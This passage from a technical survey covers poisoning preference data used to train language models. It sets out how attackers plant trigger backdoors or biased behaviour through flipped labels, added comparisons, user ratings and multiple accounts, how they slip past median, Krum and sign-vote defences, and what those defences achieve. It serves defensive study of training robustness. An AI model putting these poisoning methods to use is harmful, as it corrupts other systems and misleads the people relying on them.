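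Baumgärtner and colleagues added comparisons to public datasets so that a model would mention a chosen company or group more often, in a chosen tone. Their attack used no trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor. They added 3,500 comparisons to Stanford Human Preferences, or 1% of its size, and 2,000 to part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, or 4.6%. They trained a FLAN-T5 reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a larger FLAN-T5 language model with Best-of-N. In this method, the language model generates 32 responses to each prompt and is trained on the one the reward model scores highest. The researchers repeated this process three times.

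| Reward model | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | Stanford, clean | Stanford, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary comparisons | 71.8% | 71.8% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| Prefers the attacker's response to the original winner | 22% | 88% | 65% | 90% |

A developer who tested only ordinary comparisons would have found nothing wrong. In most of the experiments, a single round of Best-of-N at least doubled how often the language model wrote what the attacker wanted. The attack could also influence the language model before Best-of-N began, because the planted responses were among the examples the model learned to imitate.

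Planted responses can be good answers, which is a problem for a label vote. Most of the planted comparisons paired the attacker's response with one the original raters had rejected. The clean Stanford reward model, trained without the planted data, scored the attacker's response higher in 80% of these pairs. Honest raters might have voted the same way, so an attacker may be able to poison a dataset with labels that most honest raters would accept.

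DPO is open to the same kind of attack. According to Sanderson and colleagues, a paper by Pathmanathan and colleagues, first released in 2024, established that DPO is more vulnerable to backdoors than PPO. One plausible reason is that DPO trains the language model directly on the labels, while under PPO poisoned labels affect the language model only through a reward model.

PoisonBench, a benchmark from the same year, compares several generations of Qwen and Llama models trained with DPO and two related methods, according to a catalogue by the security company Promptfoo. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted PoisonBench's procedure to train Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs on which the model preferred the attacker's response from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia, and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen.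 Both models still improved on the ordinary benchmark.

Yet when the models answered new prompts, they produced the attacker's kind of response much less reliably. The paper suggests that this happens because DPO rewards the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, not the probability of the chosen one. For example, training might lower the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected response by 30. The gap widens by 20 and the loss falls, although the chosen response is about 22,000 times less likely than before. A test of which response a model prefers can therefore overstate how often users would see the attacker's kind of response.

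### Attacks by ordinary users

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like an ordinary chatbot user, can only type prompts and rate the answers. Because the model writes every response, the attacker has to write prompts that lead it to make a false claim some of the time, then upvote the false answers and downvote the true ones. The attack works best when the model makes the false claim about half the time, because the attacker can't upvote a claim the model never makes, and training can do little to make a claim more frequent if the model already always makes it.

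The main experiments used Zephyr-7B and 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker. The researchers trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes and doesn't need paired responses. They then asked the model questions without the attacker's prompts.

| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
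|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | up to 65% | no clear effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | no clear effect |
| Insecure code | | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

The multiple-choice results overstate the attack on facts, because the question includes the false claim as an option. When the model had to answer in its own words, it went back to what it had learned before, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the ratings in datasets of up to 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 bad ratings out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The insecure code is more worrying because it appeared in most answers to ordinary programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that switching a model between two behaviors it already has is easier than teaching it a new fact.

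Ten per cent of all ratings would be a huge share for one user of a popular chatbot, so the dilution tests are more realistic. In those tests, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time when 100 bad ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of bad ratings mattered more than their share. The researchers hypothesize that the bad ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other things and so don't counteract them.

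When the researchers trained on the same data with DPO, the model chose the invented animal in 11% of multiple-choice questions and described it as real in 5% of open answers. The 11% is far below the 51% to 65% that KTO produced, although the researchers call the two methods' effects comparable. How well this attack works could therefore depend heavily on the developer's training method. They didn't test the filters a commercial developer might apply to feedback, which could remove many of the attacker's odd prompts.

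### Calculating which labels to flip

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how many comparisons an attacker with full knowledge of the data would need to flip. "Offline" means that the developer collects all the comparisons before training. They proved that in log-linear DPO, flipping comparison $i$ shifts the gradient by a constant vector $v_i$. Trim-K, a defence that Yang and colleagues published later, uses this result.

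Suppose the attacker wants training to end at parameters $\theta^\dagger$. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at that point, added up over all comparisons. It isn't zero, so clean training would move away from $\theta^\dagger$. To make training stop there, the attacker needs a set of flips $F$ whose shifts cancel it:

$$\sum_{i \in F} v_i = -g^\dagger.$$

No shift is longer than $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips, and usually more, because shifts that point in different directions don't add up fully. If the longest shift has length $B$, and the cosine similarity between any two shifts is at most $\mu$ in size, then no attack with $K$ flips can succeed when

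$$\|g^\dagger\| > B\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}.$$

With $B = 1$, ten flips whose shifts point in exactly the same direction can cancel a gradient of length 10. If $\mu$ is 0.1, they can cancel at most 4.4, or 3.2 if the shifts are all at right angles to each other. A varied dataset is therefore harder to attack with a few flips. A developer can't easily use this as a guarantee, though, because calculating $g^\dagger$ requires the true labels, and the labels it holds may already be false.

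The researchers ran small experiments on Stanford Human Preferences, looking for seven flips among 50 comparisons and ten among 401. They had picked a set of flips in advance and defined the target by its effect, so they knew a solution existed. In the smaller test, the attack found exactly the right seven, and retraining produced a model about 19 times closer to the target than to the clean model. An attacker with their own target might find that no set of flips reaches it, and checking this is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. In a real language model, the shifts also change during training, which makes the calculation less reliable.

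### Poisoning more than one stage of training

Language models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers, before preference training. Sanderson and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning both stages. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests.

On its own, the first stage was easy to poison. Corrupting 2% of the examples in which the model should refuse was enough for a success rate above 90% when the trigger was present, and close to zero when it wasn't. But clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, brought the success rate back to almost nothing. With DPO, the smallest model gave these results:

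| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The researchers compare attacks by adding the two percentages, and conclude that an attack totaling 1.5% works better when split across the stages than when confined to one. The sum is a poor measure of effort because the percentages refer to different datasets. There were only 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22. Still, the results show that a handful of bad examples early in training can reduce the number of bad comparisons needed later.

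PPO was harder to poison. Corrupting 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself, and the same was true of corrupting only the fine-tuning examples. Doing both restored the backdoor in the larger models, but not at all in the smallest. Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion, because testing each stage separately would have suggested that both were safe.

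The attackers don't have to know about each other. In another test, one attacker poisoned fine-tuning and a second attacker poisoned DPO, each with a different trigger. A clean reward model gave the trained model's responses an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the first attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the second's. When both triggers appeared, the later attacker's poison had the stronger effect.

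Training with clean DPO between fine-tuning and PPO suppressed the earlier backdoor so much that a poisoned reward model couldn't bring it back, but a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO. In all these tests, poisoned fine-tuning examples did little harm when the preference data was clean, so protecting the preference labels would have been worthwhile even though the attack began in fine-tuning.

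### Attacks during online training

In online training, the developer collects judgments while the model is still learning, so an attacker can watch how the model responds and change tactics. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies such adaptive attackers and aims to certify robustness, which means proving a limit on the damage they can do.

One of its tests used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness and other qualities. The reward model was a weighted sum of features from BERT, an older language model, and it learned from numerical scores rather than comparisons. This setup is very different from a modern chatbot. Nobody seems to have published a test of an adaptive attacker against a large language model that learns online from comparisons. *LLM Hypnosis* comes closest in one respect, since its attacker has to react to what the model writes,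 but the researchers trained each model on a fixed dataset.

### Why theory can require more poison than experiments

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how many comparisons an attacker must add to a clean dataset to turn the whole model into one the attacker has chosen. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the training and can write comparisons with any features. They found attacks whose size grows in proportion to the clean dataset, which seems to conflict with experiments where 1% was enough.

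The growth comes from how little each added comparison can do. If the target model would put the attacker's preferred response ahead by a score of $x$, the comparison pulls towards the target with a strength of

$$\frac{x}{1+e^x}.$$

When $x$ is small, the two responses hardly differ and the pull is weak. When $x$ is large, the model's ranking already matches the label, so the comparison has almost no weight. The pull is strongest at $x \approx 1.28$, where it is about 0.28. Because each comparison's pull is limited, the attacker needs more comparisons as the honest dataset grows if most honest comparisons pull the other way.

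However, the result is an upper bound. It gives a number of comparisons that is enough, and a cleverer attack might need fewer. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of added comparisons:

$$n_{\text{added}} \ge 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2 \times 0.28}\big(\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}}\| - \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\big)^2 \right\rceil - n.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting parameters, $\lambda$ sets an extra penalty for moving away from them, $\epsilon$ is the error the attacker will accept, and $n$ is the size of the clean dataset. Because the formula subtracts $n$, the bound weakens as the dataset grows. If the first term is 5,000 and the clean dataset has 100,000 comparisons, the bound is −95,000, which rules out nothing. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this. Yang and colleagues nevertheless say the result shows that the number of comparisons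 the attacker needs grows linearly with the dataset, which is more than the theorems prove.

An attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour on all prompts may still need to add many comparisons. Suppose 10,000 honest comparisons are between a safe and an unsafe style of answer, and 9,000 of them favour the safe one. The attacker has to add more than 8,000 comparisons to reverse the majority. Now suppose the attacker targets only prompts that contain a rare phrase, which appears in 20 of the honest comparisons. If 18 of those favour the safe style, 17 added comparisons are enough, equal to 0.17% of the original dataset.

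This calculation assumes that the model treats prompts with the phrase as a separate case. Real models carry over some of what they learn from other prompts, so the attacker would probably need more than 17. But if no honest comparison contains the phrase, none directly counteracts the attack. The formula from Yang and colleagues also implies that a change affecting few comparisons needs few flips, because, apart from any penalty on the parameters, $g^\dagger$ depends only on comparisons that the target and clean models score differently. The low percentages in backdoor experiments are therefore compatible with the theory, which concerns a much larger change.

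Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to training with a reward model, as the target moves further from the starting model. Sanderson and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments, where poisoning 2% of the pairs was enough against DPO but 5% was not enough against PPO. The theory compares bounds for simple models that reach the exact optimum, while the experiments used neural networks trained for a limited time and an attack that targeted only prompts with a trigger. A developer choosing between the two methods should probably give more weight to the experiments.

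### Which attacks a label vote could touch

A label vote is most relevant to attackers who can only flip labels, because other raters can judge the same comparisons and outvote the attackers. None of these studies tested a sign vote.

All the shares below are shares of data, not of raters.

| Study | Attacker's share | Access needed | Goal | Could a label vote touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5% of labels | Labels | Longer answers | Yes |
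| Wu and colleagues | 0.3% of labels for safety data, often 1–10% elsewhere | Labels | Raise or lower the scores of chosen outcomes | Yes |
| *SAFER* | 0.5–5% of labels | Labels, and the inside of a reward model | Weaken judgement of safety | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | 7 of 50 labels, 10 of 401 | Labels, and knowledge of the data and training | Reach a chosen target model | Yes |
| *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* | Some or all labels on one topic | The training platform | Mislead the reward model on that topic | No, the labels change after the vote |
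| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Added comparisons equal to 1% or 4.6% of the dataset | Prompts, responses and labels | Promote or criticise a company or group | Barely, since honest raters may agree with the labels |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | 10% of pairs | Preference dataset | Produce the attacker's kind of response | Only if other raters judge the same pairs |
| Hillel and colleagues | 200 of 2,000 ratings, or 100 added to 10,000 | A user account | False claims and insecure code | Only if other raters judge the same answers |
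| Sanderson and colleagues | 1–2% of pairs for DPO; 5% for PPO, plus 2% of refusal examples | Prompts and labels, and sometimes fine-tuning examples | Harmful answers when a trigger appears | Preference pairs only, if other raters judge them |
| Nika and colleagues | Theory only, may grow with the dataset | Prompts, responses and labels | Replace the model's whole behaviour | Only if other raters judge the added pairs |

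## How a small minority gets round a majority vote

The limits on how many adversaries a majority vote can tolerate assume that honest raters vote on every question, clearly favor the right answer, and make mistakes independently of one another. They also assume that each person votes only once. When one of these assumptions fails, a group far smaller than the limit can decide the result.

### Rare prompts that honest raters never see

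Suppose 10 of 1,000 raters are adversaries who write prompts containing a phrase that no honest rater uses. They make up only 1% of the raters but cast every vote on those prompts, so taking a majority vote on the labels can't help.

A sign vote still counts the other 990 raters, but their gradients carry no information about the phrase. Some parameters may matter only when the phrase appears, such as those that represent a rare word at the input of some models. The honest raters' gradients are zero there, so the adversaries win the vote 10–0. On other parameters, the honest raters' votes depend on unrelated prompts. If those votes are effectively random, the adversaries win about 61% of rounds, lose 36% and tie the rest. On average, each of these parameters then moves a quarter of a full step per round in the adversaries' direction.

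Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, planted backdoors in federated learning models using inputs that honest participants rarely have. They trained an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a sentiment classifier to label praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Across five tasks, with 200 to 80,000 participants, the attack worked when 0.5% to 1% of participants were adversarial.

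Attackers who could send any update they liked got past every defence tested, including Krum and Multi-Krum, by keeping their updates close to the current model. Attackers who could change only their data resemble raters more closely. Krum and Multi-Krum mostly stopped these attackers on images, but Multi-Krum failed on the sentiment task.

Those tests didn't include a sign vote, but Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) tested one in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*. Their corrupt participants added a small plus sign to the corner of some pictures of sandals and labelled them as sneakers. Honest participants had many pictures of sandals, but none with the plus sign. With 10% of participants corrupt, the model trained by sign vote classified every marked sandal as a sneaker. It still classified 92.9% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with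 93.5% for a model trained by averaging without an attack.

### Assigning prompts at random

An obvious defence is to make sure that honest raters see the rare prompts too. When Wang and colleagues gave honest participants some of the rare inputs with correct labels, the attack became weaker on all five tasks. But it was still fairly strong when the attackers held half of those inputs, so a little honest coverage may not be enough.

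A developer can get much more coverage by sending every prompt to several randomly chosen raters, whoever wrote it. With 10 adversaries among 1,000 raters, a random panel of five has an adversarial majority about 7 times in a million. The prompt writer's own label shouldn't count, because an adversary who writes a prompt would then automatically get one of the five votes, which raises the chance to about 4 in 10,000, or about 60 times as high.

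Random assignment also sends prompts with the trigger phrase to honest raters, who will usually reject the harmful response. Their labels then train the model to ignore the trigger. But five labels cost five times as much as one, and a company may not be free to show one user's private conversation to others. Panels also can't help when the attacker's response is good enough for honest raters to prefer it.

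Filtering out unusual participants takes fewer resources, but it also removes honest ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, ten honest participants held correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes. Krum never selected an update from any of them, and Multi-Krum did so only occasionally, when several of them took part in the same round.

Jiang and colleagues warn of the same problem with preference data. A community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions may produce the same gradients as an attacker spreading medical misinformation. They suggest comparing updates with those of a few trusted participants, but acknowledge that this doesn't solve the underlying problem.

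### Small biases hidden in honest noise

Many defences are designed to detect values far from the rest. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can do serious damage while staying close to the average of the honest values.

A server receives gradients from 50 machines, 24 of them corrupt, and uses the median for each parameter. The honest values vary around the true gradient, and the corrupt machines all send the same value, slightly to one side of it. If two honest machines send values further out on that side, the corrupt value becomes the median. Baruch and colleagues put the largest usable shift at 1.75 standard deviations, but their calculation treats all 50 machines as honest. With 26 honest machines, two are expected to send values further out than the corrupt one when the shift is about 1.4 standard deviations.

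Suppose the true gradient is −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If the corrupt machines send about 0.13, which is well within the honest range, the median has the wrong sign. They can repeat this in every round without seeing the honest gradients, because they can estimate the average and the spread from their own data. With 20% of machines corrupt, the attack cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%. A version of the attack planted backdoors without reducing accuracy.

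The attack also works against Krum, which selects the gradient closest to its neighbours. In a model with $d$ parameters, each with noise of size $\sigma$, an honest gradient typically lies about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the average. A corrupt gradient that differs from the average by $\sigma/2$ on every parameter is only half as far away, so Krum may select it over any honest one.

More parameters give attackers more room. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault pointed out in 2018 that an attacker can put the whole permitted distance into one parameter. That distance, $\sigma\sqrt d$, is 1,000 standard deviations with a million parameters and about 84,000 with 7 billion.

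Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a check on each parameter. According to *FedGraM* (2025), Bulyan first uses a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ of the $n$ gradients, where $f$ is the number of corrupt machines it allows for. For each parameter, it then averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to the median. This blocks an enormous change to any one parameter, but Bulyan works only if fewer than a quarter of the machines are corrupt. It also failed against Baruch and colleagues' attack, which makes small changes to many parameters. According to *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023), the errors of earlier robust methods commonly grow with the number of parameters.

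### What carries over to sign votes

Attackers gain nothing by making a huge change to one parameter, because a sign vote ignores magnitude. They also have no reason to stay close to the average, since the server doesn't check for outliers.

The attack on the median also works against a majority vote. With an odd number of machines and no zeros, the median has the same sign as the majority, so an attack that reverses the median's sign also reverses the vote. The consequences can be worse for the vote, because even a narrow loss causes a full step, while a slightly wrong median causes only a small one.

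A small minority can decide a majority vote wherever honest votes are nearly tied. If the noise follows a bell curve and is 50 times as large as the gradient, honest machines get the sign right only 50.8% of the time. By the simple threshold, 1.6% of machines could then win a large vote. In a model with 7 billion parameters, if one parameter in ten were this noisy, that minority could choose the direction of 700 million small parameter updates in each round.

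The convergence theorems allow for these lost votes because each one changes the loss on honest data only slightly. But a backdoor can leave that loss almost unchanged, so the loss is the wrong measure of this threat. Many small steps toward the same hidden behaviour could add up to a backdoor. It is unknown how far attackers could push a large language model this way when it is trained with a sign vote.

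Raters who supply only labels can't choose signs parameter by parameter, but they can make their lies hard to spot by lying only on close comparisons, where honest raters also disagree. Suppose one comparison in ten is close, and honest raters pick the majority's choice 55% of the time on those and 85% of the time on the rest. An honest rater then agrees with the majority 82% of the time. An attacker who lies on every close comparison and judges the others honestly agrees 76.5% of the time. This gap is hard to detect after 100 comparisons, because chance typically moves a rater's agreement by about four percentage points. Attackers need only 9% of the votes to decide the close comparisons, and above that share, collecting more labels doesn't help.

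### Reversing steps with weak support

Ozdayi and colleagues proposed a defence that uses the margin of the vote. For each parameter, the server adds up the participants' signs. If the total reaches a set threshold in either direction, the server updates the parameter as usual. If not, it moves the parameter the opposite way.

In one test, about 34 participants took part in each round and the threshold was a margin of 7. A 21–13 vote has a margin of 8, so the step goes ahead, but a 20–14 vote has a margin of 6, so the server reverses the step. Honest participants should agree on parameters that matter for the ordinary task, but they have no reason to agree on the ones that carry the backdoor. The attackers' small lead on those parameters would then trigger the reversal, which pushes the model away from the backdoor.

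The server still averages the updates and uses the votes only to decide which parameters to reverse. With 10% of participants corrupt, this cut the success rate of the sandal backdoor from 100% to zero. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. In a test on handwritten digits, where participants had different mixes of data, success fell from 99.5% to zero and accuracy from 98.5% to 95.2%.

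The cost rises with the number of attackers, because the threshold has to rise too. These results are for clothing images, with 40 participants:

| Corrupt participants | Backdoor success, plain averaging | Backdoor success, with reversal | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, with reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.6% | 0% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 0% | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| 40% | 99.8% | 0% | 92.7% | 82.5% |

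The threshold must be higher than the number of attackers, so that they can't reach it alone, and no higher than the number of honest participants, so that they can reach it together. A developer therefore needs some idea of how many attackers there are. With 10 attackers among 1,000 raters, any threshold from 11 to 990 meets both conditions, but the lower end is useless because 990 honest raters voting at random would have a margin above 11 most of the time. A threshold high enough to exclude chance margins also reverses useful steps. For example, if honest raters are right 52% of the time, their expected margin is only about 40.

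Starting the defence late can save training time. In the clothing test, the defence started at round 41, when the backdoor worked every time, and by round 124 the backdoor no longer worked at all. A late start was less reliable on the digits. With a threshold of 7, the backdoor's success rate fell to 2% but had climbed back to 45% by round 500. Raising the threshold to 8 kept the rate at 1.4%, with 93.4% accuracy.

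The defence was much less effective when the server combined it with a sign vote instead of averaging. Ozdayi and colleagues tried several settings, some of which also limited the size of updates and added noise. The lowest backdoor success rates they achieved against the plus-sign trigger were 92.1% on clothing and 54.2% on digits. Sign votes did better against some other triggers on the digits, but these results give little reason to expect the defence to protect a sign vote.

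All these tests used small image classifiers. In preference learning, weak agreement can have innocent causes, and reversing every weakly supported step could erase what a few honest experts or speakers of a rare language have taught the model. Leaving the affected parameters unchanged instead would do less damage to honest minorities, but it wouldn't remove a backdoor the model had already learned.

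### One person with many accounts

A majority vote protects against a minority of voters, but most systems can count only accounts, not people. If one person opens 1,500 accounts alongside 1,000 honest users, that person controls 60% of the votes. Assigning accounts to panels at random then makes things worse, because most panels will have a majority of fraudulent accounts.

Giving each rater one sign vote increases an attacker's incentive to use many accounts. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 false comparisons. When the developer averages over comparisons, they have the same effect whether they come from one account or 100. Under a sign vote, splitting them across 100 accounts gives the attacker 100 votes instead of one.

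Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, is the best-studied example of an open vote on AI responses. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. It uses the votes to rank models rather than train them, but developers use the same kind of comparison for training.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many false votes an attacker would need to promote a model. The attacker must first recognise its answers. This turned out to be easy, because a simple classifier that counted words could pick out most target models with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then added false votes to a copy of the site's voting records:

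| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | False votes needed | Prompts the attacker must send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker sends far more prompts than votes because the site picks models at random and the target seldom appears.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to also use contests that don't include the target model. The site estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. If a rival has often beaten the target, a false vote for that rival against another model raises the rival's score, and the target's losses to it then lower the target's score less. With 20,000 new votes, voting only on the target's own contests raised a model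 by about four places on average. Voting strategically on every contest raised it by about ten, and voting only on contests without the target raised it by five or six.

Adding 100,000 ordinary votes from honest voters reduced the gain from the strategic attacks by at most about one place. A reward model could be open to similar indirect attacks, because a label on one comparison changes parameters that also score other responses.

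### Making fake accounts expensive and visible

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives the cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions, $m$ is the number each account may take, and the three costs are for an account, an action and the classifier that recognises the target. Without any defences, one account is enough and the whole attack costs about $440. Logins tied to a phone number or an existing online identity raise the cost of each account, and rate limits force the attacker to buy more accounts.

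The site could also ignore repeated prompts. The attacker would then have to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. Doing this for the 45,000 prompts needed to move a model from second to first would cost about $99,000. This defence wouldn't work against an owner whose model puts a hidden watermark in its text, because the owner could recognise every answer from that model.

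When the researchers published in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and further bot checks. It told them it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, but its data can't show how often such attacks succeed unnoticed.

Detecting attackers from their votes is difficult. The researchers compared each user's votes with normal voting patterns and flagged those that would be very unlikely for an honest user. This caught attackers who voted at random when their target didn't appear, but attackers could avoid detection by following the public ranking instead. To catch them, the researchers added noise to the published scores, so that anyone copying the ranking would also copy its errors. Adding more noise caught more attackers but made the leaderboard less accurate.

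Min and colleagues ran into similar limits:

- Suspending users who cast 100 identical votes in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy, but attackers can vary their votes.
- The test for unusual voting worked against one of the strategic attacks until the attackers made about 20% of their votes look normal. Detection then fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its gain.
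- Discarding votes that contradicted the historical odds reduced a gain of about ten places to six or seven. The strictest version discarded any result to which past votes gave less than a 30% chance, which would also remove honest votes for an underdog.

Looking for accounts that behave alike can fail because honest users can behave alike too. In federated learning, FoolsGold gives less weight to participants whose updates point in similar directions. In Ozdayi and colleagues' tests with 10% corrupt participants, the backdoor still worked at least 98.5% of the time. Honest participants with similar data looked as coordinated as the attackers.

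Identity checks are therefore probably more useful than vote analysis alone. They are easier to run on a few hundred paid raters than on millions of chatbot users, some of whom may vote differently or stop voting if they have to identify themselves. Identity checks also can't stop an attacker who hires real people.

### Many raters who make the same mistakes

A developer can verify that every rater is a different person or model and still have few independent opinions. Kohli found that nine AI judges from seven developers were worth only about two independent votes. Agreement among such judges is weaker evidence than it appears. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items.

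The panel did little better than its best member on one test and worse on the others. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best judge 95.5%. This result shows that adding judges to a good one can lower accuracy, although a developer can identify the best judge only by checking against known answers. On one of the language tests, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

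Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike, raising the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's worth from 2.2 votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

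More complex ways of combining the votes didn't solve the problem either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. A method that accounted for the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another.

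These measurements concern ordinary mistakes, but shared weaknesses also help an attacker. If five of nine judges are built on the same model, a response that fools that model can win the vote 5–4. Developers could count all judges built on one model as a single vote, but that wouldn't remove the correlations between different companies' models. On the language tests, those correlations were almost as strong as the ones between models from the same company.

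Human raters can become correlated in the same way if they rely on the same AI assistant. Suppose 300 of 1,000 raters copy an assistant's choice, and the other honest raters are right 75% of the time. On comparisons that the assistant gets wrong, attackers need only 34 of the 1,000 accounts to make the wrong answer the expected winner, compared with 334 if nobody used the assistant. Attackers can easily find those comparisons by asking the assistant themselves.

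If more than half the raters copy the assistant, its mistakes win the majority vote even when there are no attackers. Identity checks wouldn't reveal the problem, because every account belongs to a real person. A developer could run popular assistants on the same comparisons and look for raters who repeat the assistants' mistakes unusually often, though this requires some comparisons with known answers.

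Kohli recommends measuring how many independent votes a panel is worth and treating its results with caution if that number is less than half the number of judges. Halving the average correlation to about 0.20 would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and AI models could achieve this.

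## When honest raters disagree

The guarantee for sign voting assumes that honest participants all estimate the same gradient and that their estimates differ only by random noise. But raters can also disagree because they have different preferences. Sign voting can then converge to the wrong point even without an attacker, and robust aggregation rules can do more harm than the attack they are meant to stop.

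### A sign vote follows the median

Ordinary training moves each parameter according to the mean gradient. Chen, Chen and colleagues showed in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019) that a sign vote follows the sign of the median instead. If the median gradient is positive, so is every gradient above it, and together with the median they form a majority.

Their example has one parameter $x$ and three participants, whose ideal values for it are 1, 2 and 10. Each participant's loss is half the squared distance between $x$ and their ideal, so the gradients are $x-1$, $x-2$ and $x-10$. A positive gradient is a vote to lower $x$.

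| $x$ | Gradients | Mean gradient | Averaging | Sign vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −8.5 | −2.8 | raise | raise, 2–1 |
| 3 | 2, 1, −7 | −1.3 | raise | lower, 2–1 |
| 5 | 4, 3, −5 | 0.7 | lower | lower, 2–1 |

The vote settles at 2, where the average loss is 10.8. The lowest average loss is 8.1, at the mean of the three ideals, 13/3.

If the third participant is lying, the vote gives the better answer, because the two honest ideals average 1.5, which is much closer to 2 than to 13/3. The vote's result would still be 2 if the third ideal were a million. This protects against a liar but also overrides a sincere person with unusual needs.

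Disagreement causes no error when it is symmetric. If three raters have ideals of 1, 2 and 3, the median and the mean are both 2. Error comes from lopsided disagreement, such as when many people mildly prefer one answer and a few strongly prefer another.

Chen and colleagues proved a general bound for $T$ rounds of sign voting:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\|\nabla f(x_t)\|_1 \le \frac32\sqrt{\frac{dLD_f}{T}} + \frac2T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\|m_t-\nabla f(x_t)\|_1 + 2d\sigma_m.$$

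Here $m_t$ is the expected median gradient, $\nabla f(x_t)$ is the mean gradient, and $d$ is the number of parameters. The constant $L$ bounds the curvature of the loss, $D_f$ is how far the loss could fall from its starting value, and $\sigma_m$ measures the random noise in the median. More rounds shrink the first term, and larger batches shrink the last. The middle term is the gap between the median and the mean, which more training doesn't remove.

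An upper bound might be too pessimistic, so Chen and colleagues also proved that for some problems the gradient stays at least as large as this gap. The three-person example behaves this way, since at $x=2$ the median gradient is zero but the mean gradient is −7/3.

### Adding noise to recover the mean

One fix is to add random noise to each gradient before taking its sign, as StoSignSGD does, so that the gradient's size affects the result again. For symmetric, single-peaked noise of size $b$, the expected median differs from the mean by at most order $1/b$.

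In the example at $x=3$, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 makes the three participants vote to raise $x$ with probabilities of 42%, 46% and 76%. The majority then votes to raise $x$ 57% of the time, whereas without noise it never does. With the noise, the majority is equally likely to raise or lower $x$ at about 4.2, which is close to 13/3.

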